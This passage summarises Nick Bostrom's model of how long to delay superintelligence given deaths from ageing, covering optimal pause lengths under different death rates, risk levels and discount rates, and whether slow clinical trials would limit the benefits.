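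Bostrom accepts that medical progress without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, they might wait 50 years for superintelligence with a lower risk of dying than from waiting ten years today. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of 50%, the best pause lasts 1.3 years at current death rates. If death rates fall before launch to the level he expects superintelligence to achieve, the best pause lengthens to 6.3 years, or to almost 15 if people discount the future at 1.5% a year instead of 3%.

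He doubts that death rates will fall so quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach patients worldwide. But trials would also slow treatments invented by a superintelligence. If trials are scarcer than ideas, a superintelligence would mostly add to the queue of drugs waiting for testing, and delaying it would lead to fewer deaths than assumed in the model. Speeding up trials could then save more people than speeding up AI. But Bostrom expects superintelligence to do far more than suggest drugs. If only a superintelligence could reverse ageing, narrow tools would provide a much smaller share of the benefits people lose by waiting.
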